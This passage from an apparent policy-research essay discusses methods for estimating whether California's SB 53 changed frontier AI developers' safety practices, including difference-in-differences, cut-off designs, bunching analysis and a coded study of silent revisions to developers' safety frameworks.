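| 12 | 5 | 792 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 5 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 0.17 |

With only one uncovered developer, no result could reach the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, even if every covered developer overhauled its testing and the uncovered one changed nothing. Finding two more uncovered developers would help far more than refining the index.

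With group sizes fixed, there are 21 ways to assign coverage among the seven companies in the AI Safety Index. For the overall score, 15 of these assignments give an estimate at least as high as the actual estimate of −0.15, so the p-value is 15/21, or 0.71. For risk assessment, the real assignment gives the highest estimate, but two others tie with it because Anthropic's grade also did not change, so the p-value is 3/21, or 0.14.

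Even a very small p-value would not show that the law caused the difference. Reshuffling which developers count as covered makes sense when any five could equally well have been covered, as in a lottery, but SB 53 covers the developers with the most computing power and revenue. Suppose the law had no effect, but the five largest developers each gained 4 points because they had released the most capable models, and the other seven each gained 2. The test would still return 1/792, because of the difference in size. A useful check is to run the same test on changes from before the law. If the five largest developers already stood out in 2024, their standing out in 2026 is only weak evidence that the law had an effect. Restricting the comparison to developers near the thresholds would make reshuffling more defensible, but would leave even fewer developers to reshuffle.

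### Building a better comparison, and bounding the error

Synthetic control replaces the plain average of uncovered developers with a weighted one. For each covered developer, the researcher looks for non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the weighted average of uncovered developers follow the covered developer's scores before the law. Suppose a covered developer scored 5, 7 and 9 in the three years before the law, while uncovered developer A scored 4, 6 and 8, and uncovered developer B scored 8, 10 and 12. Weighting A by three quarters and B by one quarter gives 5, 7 and 9. If A scores 9 and B scores 13 after the law, the synthetic developer (their weighted average) scores 10. If the covered developer scores 13, the estimated effect is 3.

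The best-known application also concerns a Californian law. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, compared California with a weighted average of other American states to estimate how its 1988 tobacco-control programme affected cigarette sales. They had nearly two decades of annual sales data from before the programme to match on. The AI Safety Index has only three readings from before SB 53 took effect, and weights can fit three noisy readings by chance.

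A weighted average also cannot exceed its highest component. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 2.64 and the better of the two Chinese developers scored 0.62, so no weighted average of the two would be close to Anthropic's score. In the White House scores, every Frontier Model Forum member likewise scored higher than every non-member. Synthetic control therefore adds little for the leading developers beyond making the lack of a comparable company obvious, whereas plain difference-in-differences would produce an estimate even without one. Synthetic control might work for a covered developer with middling scores, if researchers can find uncovered developers that score above and below it.

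Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, start from the expectation that trends will not be exactly parallel and ask how far apart they would have to be to overturn the result. One version of their method uses the period before the law as a yardstick:

difference in drift after the law ≤ *M* × largest difference in drift before it.

The researcher chooses *M*. Suppose the estimate from the 20-item index is 2 points, and the gap between the groups never changed by more than 1 point from one year to the next before the law. With *M* = 1, the drift after the law can differ by at most 1 point either way, so the effect lies between 1 and 3. With *M* = 2, it lies between 0 and 4, and the researcher can no longer rule out that the law did nothing. A real application would widen both ranges for sampling error. Readers who disagree about parallel trends can then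 argue about whether the groups could have diverged twice as fast as they ever had before.

The estimate for the AI Safety Index's overall score becomes positive when the starting point is December 2025, the last edition before SB 53 took effect, because both Chinese developers lost ground in the following months. DeepSeek, for example, went from F in July 2025 to D in December and back to F. But in the five months before December, the Chinese developers had gained on the covered developers by more than they later lost, so the range includes zero at an *M* below 1.

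These bounds do not account for spillovers. Spillovers from SB 53 could begin only once developers expected the law, so earlier divergences can't be used to estimate their size. A researcher has to estimate them separately, from shared customers, borrowed wording and staff moves, and add them to the measured effect, as with the 1 point that raised the effect from 2 to 3.

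## Using the revenue and compute cut-offs

The covered developers in the comparisons above are much larger than the uncovered ones. Comparing developers just above and just below SB 53's thresholds could narrow that gap. Suppose two companies have each trained a frontier model, and one earned $510 million last year while the other earned $490 million. They are probably similar in most respects, but only the first is subject to the heavier duties. If it tests its models far more thoroughly, the law is a likely reason.

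Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The researcher plots some measure of practice, *Y*, against the quantity that decides coverage, *X* (here revenue), fits a smooth curve on each side of the cut-off *c*, and measures the gap between the curves where they reach it:

effect at the cut-off = (average *Y* as *X* approaches *c* from above) − (average *Y* as *X* approaches *c* from below).

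Larger companies may test more than smaller ones for many reasons, and the design allows for that. It only assumes that, without the law, testing would rise smoothly with revenue, with no jump at $500 million. This assumption fails if another rule starts at the same point or if companies can choose which side of the line they are on. The method also needs plenty of companies close to the line. Its results apply only to companies of about that size, so a jump at $500 million would be little evidence of the law's effect on a company as large as Google.

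### Water suppliers in Massachusetts

In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to require community water suppliers to report to their customers each year on water quality, including any violations of federal standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report to households. Smaller ones only had to make it available, for example by printing it in a local newspaper. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998.

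Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, followed 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the duty to mail reports cut total violations among the larger suppliers by 30% to 44%, and the more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. According to their later commentary, these suppliers had averaged about one violation every two years before 1998, so total violations fell by roughly 0.15 to 0.22 per supplier per year.

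Their design borrows from both regression discontinuity and difference-in-differences. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, set out the model when they extended the work to the whole country:

violations = *θ* × (above the line × 1998 or later) + (smooth function of size × 1998 or later) + supplier effect + state-and-year effect + error.

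The smooth function absorbs any gradual change in how size relates to violations after 1998, so *θ* captures only an abrupt change at 10,000 customers. Because the model fits this function to suppliers of every size, the estimate depends less on suppliers near the cut-off than a pure regression discontinuity estimate would, but the researcher has to get the function's shape about right.

The national study covered 46,900 suppliers and three size cut-offs. Suppliers with more than 500 customers had to publish a report, those with 10,000 had to mail it, and those with 100,000 also had to post it online. The requirement to publish cut health-based violations by about 33%. But the requirement to mail, which had seemed so effective in Massachusetts, had no significant effect when the team tested it separately, and only a small one in a model that combined all three cut-offs. The main result also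 disappeared in one check, when the team dropped every supplier with more than 10,000 customers and kept the curved function of size. The water studies are decent evidence that disclosure can change what organisations do, but I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages.

The studies also disagree on why disclosure worked. In their commentary, Bennear and Olmstead favoured political pressure from customers and thought internal learning unlikely, since suppliers already had to report violations to the state. Baker and colleagues later favoured learning and better processes, partly because suppliers responded much the same whatever their customers' income or politics. Some of the measured improvement may not reflect cleaner water, because earlier research in Massachusetts had found suppliers sampling strategically to avoid detecting violations. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally.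 An AI developer that designs its own tests has more scope to avoid detecting problems in this way.

Two of their checks would be useful for SB 53. They tested for an effect as if the law had started in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997, and found none. They also looked for other rules that began at the same sizes, and found only a small fund for technical help to suppliers with up to 10,000 customers, worth less than $350 per supplier per year. SB 53 would do badly on the second check because New York and Illinois copied its thresholds, so from January 2027 a jump at $500 million could come from any of the three laws. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* notes that a federal executive order of 2023 had already used the 10²⁶ line, so data from before SB 53 may also reflect that order's influence.

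### How companies stay below a line

Companies have more control over their size than a water supplier has over the number of people in its town. American accounting rules show how companies can respond when a costly duty depends on their size.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the managers of listed companies to assess their internal financial controls, and an outside auditor to attest to the result. The SEC let companies postpone compliance if their public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used that cut-off to isolate the rule's effects. The rule made companies report earnings more conservatively, but it also imposed costs and on balance reduced the market value of small firms.

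Some companies had gathered just below $75 million, though. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) showed how they stayed there. Exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, compared both with similar companies already subject to the rule and with their own behaviour before the act. The SEC measured float on the last trading day of a company's second fiscal quarter. A draft of the paper reports that exempt companies disclosed more bad news and lower earnings in that quarter, which would lower the share price when float was measured. Companies further below the cut-off did less of all this.

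To measure such avoidance, researchers look for bunching, an unusual number of companies just under a threshold. In *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, Dharmapala (2023) grouped companies by float into $1 million bands. He fitted a smooth curve to the number in each band between $50 million and $150 million, leaving out the range from $66 million to $83 million, where avoidance might have distorted the count. He then used the curve to estimate how many companies would have been in that range without the rule. From 2003 to 2015, there were 151 more yearly observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 he expected, an excess of about 13%. There was no detectable excess before the act, and almost none after 2009.

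That is a fairly modest response to a rule that small companies complained about bitterly. Dharmapala warns that a modest response doesn't prove the rule was cheap to comply with, because companies may also stay above the cut-off when avoiding the rule is expensive.

Even modest bunching can badly bias a comparison at the threshold. For example, 20 AI developers might be just below a threshold and 20 just above it, with half of each group running controlled trials of biological-weapons uplift. If the law has no effect on testing, but six of the developers above the threshold that run no trials hold down their size to avoid the paperwork, then 10 of the 14 developers left above it run trials (71%), compared with 10 of the 26 below it (38%). A researcher would credit the law with a 33-percentage-point increase in testing, even though the whole difference comes from those six developers moving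 below the threshold.

To deal with manipulation, Iliev predicted each company's position in 2004 from its float in 2002, before companies had reason to alter it. Dharmapala describes the study's sample as 301 firms. An equivalent for AI would use revenue from before the bill existed. This would probably predict coverage badly because a young developer's revenue can multiply within a year, so revenue in 2024 might be a poor guide to which side of $500 million the company would be on in 2026.

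Brookings relays a worry that developers will keep models just under 10²⁶ operations or arrange their businesses to stay under $500 million in revenue. Avoiding the revenue cut-off seems unlikely to me. SB 53 counts revenue over a full calendar year, so a developer couldn't time its revenue around a single measurement date, and it includes affiliates' revenue, so splitting the company wouldn't help. Turning away customers to avoid writing a safety framework would make little sense. Holding down compute is more plausible, especially as better algorithms let developers build more capable models with less of it. But there are too few developers to estimate a smooth distribution of training compute and measure the excess of models just below the cut-off. A researcher would need direct evidence, such as a planning document that limited a training run to 9 × 10²⁵ operations because of the law.

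### Where the developers stand

Nobody outside the companies can place every developer on both the revenue and compute scales, and published accounts conflict over which models exceed the compute threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts put only a few models above 10²⁶ operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. Brookings claims that no current model meets the threshold, which it describes as "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs".

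Brookings is almost certainly wrong about this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, lists the original GPT-4 among models known to have used more than 10²⁵ operations in training. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the largest models were already within a factor of ten of California's 10²⁶ threshold that year. Brookings also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. If nobody had trained a model above 10²⁶, the law could cover those companies only if they had started training one.

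The table shows what can be said about the main developers. Few of the entries are numbers, because the developers have published so little.

| Developer | Revenue, with affiliates | Largest model | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well above $500 million | Above 10²⁶ by October 2025, on outside estimates | None that affects coverage |
| xAI | Above, counting the social network X | Above 10²⁶ by October 2025, on outside estimates | Which of Elon Musk's other companies count |
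| Google, Meta, Microsoft | More than 100 times the threshold | No official figure; Brookings counts them as covered | When each crossed 10²⁶ |
| Anthropic | Well above $500 million | No official figure; Brookings counts it as covered | When it crossed 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek | Not public | Below 10²⁶ in October 2025, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins | Later models; the revenue of affiliates |

None of the developers whose revenue is clear from the table is close to $500 million. Mistral and Cohere are obvious ones to check, but a developer near that line is useful for this design only if it has also trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. Neither Brookings nor Singer and Phillips-Robins name a developer that has done so while earning less than $500 million, though both pieces are short explainers rather than surveys. Even with 46,900 water suppliers, Baker and colleagues found so few near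 the 500-customer line that they preferred difference-in-differences. A regression discontinuity at SB 53's revenue line would have perhaps one or two developers on each side, or none.

More developers may sit near the compute line, but outsiders can't measure their distance from it. When a developer publishes enough about a model, a common rule of thumb gives

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

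where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers (only the active ones, if the model uses a fraction of them at a time) and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens would need about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the two inputs are guesses and the result could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the true figure lies between 3.75 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is no help in deciding whether the law applies.

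For several models, developers disclose too little even for that. Epoch AI found candidates for its list of models above 10²⁵ by looking for models that scored as well on benchmarks as ones it knew to be above that threshold. This is reasonable for compiling a list but poorly suited to sorting developers for this study, because developers with more capable models have more reason to test them, whatever the law requires. A jump in testing at the estimated threshold might therefore reflect only capability, not the law's effect.

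Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, covering research, training and everyday model use. These estimates show which developers had enough computing capacity for a training run above 10²⁶ operations, but a developer with that much capacity may use most of it to serve customers or spread it over many smaller models.

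### What counts towards the totals

The statute counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Suppose reinforcement learning adds 3 × 10²⁵ operations to the model trained with 7.5 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, which makes its developer a frontier developer, but an estimate based only on the original run would leave it out. Developers seldom publish the size of this later training. A company could also cross the compute threshold months after release by continuing to train an existing model, and outsiders might not notice if the model's name stayed the same.

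Counting affiliates can change a developer's revenue total just as much. xAI combined with the social network X in 2025, so X's sales count towards xAI's total, however little its chatbot earns. DeepSeek grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, whose income may count too if the same people control both. Brookings leaves affiliates out of its description of the revenue threshold, as do Singer and Phillips-Robins. A researcher who used either definition could put a young company with a rich owner in the wrong group.

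Mistakes of this kind usually make a law look weaker than it is. Let *p* be the share of developers labelled "covered" that the law doesn't bind, and *q* the share of those labelled "uncovered" that it does. If the mistakes have nothing to do with how the developers behave, then

measured difference = true effect × (1 − *p* − *q*).

With five developers in each group and one misclassified in each, *p* and *q* are both 0.2, and a true effect of 4 points on a 20-point index would be estimated as 2.4. But the misclassification may well be related to behaviour. A secretive developer above the compute line is easy to mistake for an uncovered one, and it will probably also score badly on an index based on published evidence. Its low score lowers the uncovered average and makes the law look more effective than it is.

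Baker and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They knew each supplier's population in 2014 but not in 1998, when the duties began, so they may have misclassified some suppliers. They reran the analysis without suppliers within 10%, 20% and 30% of the 500-customer line, and the result held. A researcher could likewise drop every AI developer whose estimated compute is within a factor of three of 10²⁶. That would make misclassification less likely, but it would also exclude the developers near the threshold, which a cut-off design depends on.

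In any study of whether SB 53 made companies publish frameworks, it would be circular to treat only the companies that published one as covered by the law, because every company that ignored the law would be counted as uncovered. New York's registration scheme may offer a better source from 2027. If the state publishes the register, researchers can see which companies consider themselves large frontier developers, though companies that wrongly fail to register will still be missing.

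### Following developers across a line

A researcher can also follow a single developer as it crosses a threshold and compare the change in its practices with the change at developers that stayed on the same side. This design doesn't require many companies near the threshold, and each developer's earlier practices serve as its baseline.

Researchers cannot use the revenue cut-off to study SB 53 alone. A developer's tier depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year, so a frontier developer that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes subject to the heavier duties on 1 January 2027, the day New York's RAISE Act takes effect. Researchers could measure only the combined effect of the state laws on such a developer.

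A developer can cross the compute line on any day by starting a large enough training run. If its revenue is already above the cut-off, all of SB 53's duties then apply at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are candidates for such a crossing, since Brookings counts them as covered and Singer and Phillips-Robins did not name them among the developers already above the line in October 2025. But any of them that crossed before January 2026 became subject to the law on the same day as OpenAI, which leaves no separate date to study. I don't know of any developer with a publicly documented crossing during 2026.

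Even a documented crossing of the compute cut-off would be hard to interpret, because the developer crosses it by training a bigger model, which is itself a good reason to run more tests. Researchers can partly address this by looking at how the same developer's testing changed at earlier increases in scale. If it added two new kinds of test each time its training compute tripled, and then added six when it tripled its compute again and crossed 10²⁶, the earlier pattern would not account for the extra four. The duties apply once training has begun, perhaps months before the public hears of the model, so a researcher who uses the release date would wrongly count some of the response as happening before the duties applied.

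### Comparing the two tiers of duties

SB 53 also makes it possible to compare the basic facts that every frontier developer must publish about a new model with the risk summaries that it requires only of large ones. Suppose that after the law takes effect, large developers report 30 percentage points more of the risk items and 10 points more of the basic facts, while smaller frontier developers report 15 points more of the risk items and 10 points more of the basic facts. The estimate is

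(30 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 15 points.

Subtracting the change in reporting of basic facts removes the effect of any general trend toward fuller reports, provided that the trend affects both kinds of item equally. Subtracting the smaller developers' change removes the effect of a wider rise in interest in catastrophic risk.

This measures only disclosure. To measure practice, a researcher could ask outside evaluators which developers gave them access to models before release, for how long and on what terms, and then compare the tiers. Evaluators' records would also cover developers that published nothing. The comparison still needs some smaller frontier developers, and the sources above identify none.

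The water studies suggest another reason for caution, because having to publish a report had a clearer effect than having to mail it. If AI developers likewise respond to having to publish anything at all, both tiers will improve, and comparing them will miss most of the law's effect. The parallel is loose, though, because a small water supplier that had to publish still had to reveal its violations, while a smaller AI developer's report need not mention catastrophic risk.

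The number of developers that these designs can study should grow over time. A projection by Epoch AI suggests that fixed compute thresholds will cover a large number of models unless lawmakers raise them. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must report each year on whether to update SB 53's definitions, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins. If California raised its compute threshold, some developers would lose their duties under SB 53 even though their models and revenue had not changed. Researchers could then check whether those developers kept running the same tests, although the developers would be fully free to stop only if New York and Illinois raised their thresholds too.

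## Comparing successive versions of safety frameworks

Too few developers are currently near SB 53's thresholds for a cut-off design to work. A researcher can instead compare successive versions of one developer's safety framework, using each older version as the baseline for the next. Anthropic alone published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. However, this method only detects changes in a developer's commitments, not in its practices.

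### Turning two documents into a list of changes

The researcher first has to collect every version, which is difficult because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found nine such replacements. Most only corrected typing errors or links, but the file that Meta substituted for version 1.1 of its framework in March 2025 contained two material changes. One deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models in scope, so the framework no longer covered a model that merely equalled the most capable ones. It is therefore wise to save each file with its date and a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if any character changes. The Internet Archive holds many superseded versions, and policy archives hold some, such as AGORA's dated record *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version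 2.0*.

The researcher should also save the developer's own account of each revision, such as a changelog, a blog post or a redline (a copy of the document with every edit marked). These accounts can change too. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, introduced a lower tier of thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in a note added to a seven-month-old blog post. A researcher who saved that post only in September 2025 would have missed the note.

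The researcher next splits each version into commitments. Zhu counts any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly, including "we will", "we aim to", "we may" and plain descriptions such as "we test our models". Zhu excludes definitions, general remarks about risk and reports of past tests. The researcher then looks for each old commitment's counterpart anywhere in the new version, searches the new version for commitments that had no predecessor, and assigns each commitment a code.

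| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | No material change | A developer renumbers its capability levels |
| Strengthened | The commitment binds the developer more tightly | "We aim to test" becomes "we will test" (invented) |
| Weakened | It binds the developer less tightly | Meta's response to a high-risk model goes from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Removed | It has no counterpart | Anthropic drops a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards |
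| Moved | It survives only in another document or as a non-binding recommendation | Anthropic's promises on security audits |
| Added | It is new | Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels |

The coder needs a rule for which changes count as material. In Zhu's codebook, a change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the wording binds them, what they disclose, or what follows from a result. The codebook ranks "must", "will" and plain statements of practice as the strongest wording, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". If a commitment becomes stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu codes it as weakened and flags it as mixed.

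Finally, a second person should code the same passages without seeing the first person's answers. Even with a detailed codebook, reasonable people will disagree, as one short sentence from Google DeepMind shows.

### How Google DeepMind lost its "2x"

Zhu quotes the threshold for models that speed up AI research from two versions of Google DeepMind's safety framework. Under version 2.0 (February 2025), a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 (September 2025) requires that the model "has been used" this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

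The company renamed the level from "uplift" to "acceleration", but the two sentences plainly concern the same thing, so a coder would match them. The company also removed the 2x figure and the word "can", and replaced a fixed comparison period with an undefined one.

Zhu codes the change as weakened because the threshold no longer includes the 2x figure. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also list it as a loss of precision. Under Zhu's codebook, however, anything after "e.g." is an illustration, and a change to an illustration is immaterial if the rule stays the same, so a strict coder could disregard the missing figure. Another coder could object that "substantially" is undefined without it.

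The removal of "can" is better evidence for the code. A model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody had yet used that way, met the old definition and apparently does not meet the new one. It is unclear whether the third change made the threshold easier or harder to reach. The threshold is easier to reach if "historical rates" include the slower years before 2020, and harder if they include faster years after 2024.

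The last code covers how openly the developer disclosed the change. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of critical capabilities. Readers could learn from this that some thresholds had changed, but not that this one no longer included a number, so Zhu records the change as partially announced.

None of this shows whether Google DeepMind changed how it assesses its models. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) allows staff to judge this threshold partly from what they know about the company's own progress in speeding up research, and so does version 3.1. Staff may still treat a doubling as the warning line, or may never have done so.

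### The silent revision rate

Zhu applied this procedure across the industry, using a collection of 43 framework files, including replaced versions, and nine companion documents from the twelve developers that published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. Seven of these developers had released at least two labelled versions, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs for the main analysis, producing 710 coded commitments.

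The study's main question was how many material changes a reader could identify from the developer's own account of the revision. A change is announced if the account identifies it and its direction, even as one of a class, such as "we loosened our security requirements". It is partially announced if the account names the class but not the direction or substance, and silent if the account does not identify it at all. For one pair of versions, let *M* be the number of material changes, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number silent. Then

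strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*.

Zhu could calculate rates for eight of the twelve pairs of versions because those eight came with an account of the changes. Anthropic's revision from version 1.0 to 2.0 had 79 material changes, of which 32 were partially announced and 12 were silent. The strict rate counts both groups and is 44/79, or 0.56. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 12/79, or 0.15.

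| Revision | Date of later version | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | February 2026 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
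| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Across the eight pairs, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent on the strict measure and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. Longer accounts did not seem to help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of that revision's 86 material changes were silent on the strict measure. Zhu suggests that itemised lists work better, since accounts with more items tended to have a smaller share of silent changes on the strict measure (a rank correlation of −0.58). But long revisions produce long lists, and the correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes.

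Publishing a redline prevents silent changes, almost by definition. Anthropic published redlines for five revisions, which Zhu scored as zero and left out of the averages. As a check, Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. With only the accompanying prose, two of them would have counted as silent on the strict measure.

The rates also depend on how finely the coder splits the text. The strict rate falls to 0.49 if the coder counts whole sections instead of single commitments and treats a section as announced when any change in it was announced.

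Zhu also found that 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs (75%) weakened, removed or moved a commitment. (The study's main table adds up to 307 changes.) Leaving out the mixed changes lowers the share to 70%. The 75% figure doesn't measure how much laxer the frameworks became as a whole, because it excludes the 173 commitments that developers added. If those additions are included, fewer than half of all material changes were weakenings.

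Developers seemed less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings, and weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient measure, the figures were almost the same, at 33% and 30%. So developers mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about the weakenings. Zhu does not infer that developers meant to hide anything.

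The silent revision rate measures how openly a developer revises its framework, not which safety methods it uses. Abandoning biological-weapons trials would not raise the rate if the developer announced the change plainly, while doubling the number of participants in those trials would raise it if the developer updated its framework without an announcement.

### Before and after January 2026

SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes, which gives some reason to expect more openness from 2026 onwards. Zhu therefore split the eight pairs by whether the later version appeared before or after 1 January 2026. On the strict measure, 92 of 153 changes (60%) were silent before that date and 160 of 239 (67%) after it. The share of weakenings, which Zhu could calculate for all twelve pairs, fell from 78% to 72%.

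Zhu makes no causal claim from these figures, and a permutation test supports that caution. There are 56 ways to choose which three of the eight revisions to label "before". In 11 of them, including the real one, silence rises by at least the observed 6.8 points, so the one-sided p-value is 11/56, or 0.20. A researcher who expected silence to fall would instead count the labelings in which it rises by at most 6.8 points or falls, which gives 46/56, or 0.82. The data do not show that the law made revisions either more or less open.

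Much of the apparent rise comes from comparing different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have pairs of versions on both sides of the date. The strict rate of silence rose from 0.56 to 0.67 at Anthropic but fell from 0.75 to 0.48 at Google DeepMind, an average fall of about 8 percentage points. The share of weakenings also changed inconsistently, rising from 82% to 93% at Anthropic and from 59% to 71% at xAI but falling from 74% to 38% at Google DeepMind.

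The split also excludes xAI, because xAI published no account of any of its four revisions and Zhu's rate is undefined without one. Counting all of xAI's changes as silent gives rates of 69% before and 72% after, which halves the rise. xAI's latest revision may be more interesting than the average for studying SB 53. It made 44 material changes in June 2026, and Zhu found no published justification for them, though the search may have missed one.

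The date SB 53 took effect is a poor dividing line for comparing framework versions. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework a week before Newsom signed the law, and xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework on 30 December 2025 with a document whose title closely follows the statute's term, "frontier AI framework". Both revisions count as "before". The EU's Code of Practice also already asked its signatories for a changelog stating how and why a framework had changed.

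### Traces of the law in single sentences

Individual changes can reveal more about a law's influence than averages do. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, citing alignment "with regulatory obligations" in its changelog. SB 53 and the EU Code both require a review at least once a year. Microsoft did not name either, but one or both appear to have led it to relax a commitment that went further than the law required. Although this changed paperwork rather than a safety method, it is a rare case of a developer citing regulation as its reason, and it suggests that a legal minimum can lead companies to weaken commitments that exceed it.

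The wording of a new passage may also show which law the developer had in mind. In December 2025, xAI's framework set a measurable condition for releasing a system: a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. By June 2026, xAI had replaced this with a general promise to apply acceptance criteria to each "systemic risk". That is the EU's term, whereas California's statute refers to "catastrophic risk". The change suggests that xAI was responding to the EU law, but it doesn't rule out California's influence, because a company that wants one document to cover both laws has to choose which terms to use.

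Wording borrowed from a law is good evidence that the law shaped the document, but weak evidence about what the developer does in practice. xAI may have kept running the same test with the same pass mark after deleting it from the document.

### Language models as coders

Because coding 710 commitments by hand is slow, Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the work. One model helped with the first pass, after which Zhu decided the codes for 244 commitments individually and spot-checked the rest. The same model then coded all the commitments three more times without seeing the earlier codes. Zhu reviewed the 249 commitments where any of these runs disagreed, and fresh copies of the model coded those again. Two other Claude models separately coded a sample of fifty.

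The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Raw percentages can make coding look more reliable than it is. In one of Zhu's checks, two rounds of coding agreed on whether a change was material in 93% of the disputed rows, but alpha was only 0.43. Almost all of those rows were material, so two rounds of random coding in the same proportions would have disagreed only about 12% of the time.

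In the sample of fifty, the two other models agreed closely with Zhu's codes on whether a change was material (alphas of 0.94 and 1.00) and on what kind of change it was (0.92 for both). They agreed much less on whether the developer had announced the change (0.59 and 0.60), falling below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether to code a change as announced or partially announced.

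In Zhu's review of disputed rows, the strict rate barely changed between the earlier and final codes, from 0.67 to 0.64, but the lenient rate fell from 0.53 to 0.30. Researchers comparing two periods should therefore rely on the strict rate and code both periods with the same version of the rules.

No human coded the documents independently of Zhu, who also wrote the codebook and had a hypothesis to test. This is the study's main weakness, as Zhu acknowledges. The models used for coding all come from Anthropic, so they may agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's policy also supplies two of the eight scored revisions. There is no sign that the models favoured it, but repeating the coding with another company's model would be an easy check. Zhu cites research by Pangakis and colleagues showing that the accuracy of such coding varies from task to task, so good results on other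 tasks cannot replace a comparison with human coders on this one.

Coders, whether human or automated, should not know which version came first, so a researcher can remove the dates and show half the pairs in reverse order. In the reversed pairs, the coder should record weakenings as strengthenings and additions as removals. A coder who reports mostly weakenings in both orders is biased towards seeing them. The researcher should also measure errors separately for documents from before and after the law. Equal error rates would only make a real difference look smaller. But lawyers may have written more of the later documents, and a coder who struggles with phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where necessary" would then make more errors on those documents, which could create a false difference.

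### A baseline from late 2025

Counting changes does not measure how good a framework was to begin with. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored the same twelve developers' frameworks as they stood shortly before SB 53 took effect. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance of the whole process. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave firm promises higher scores than discretionary ones.

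| Developer | Score | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | NVIDIA | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect impossible standards. (SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third.)

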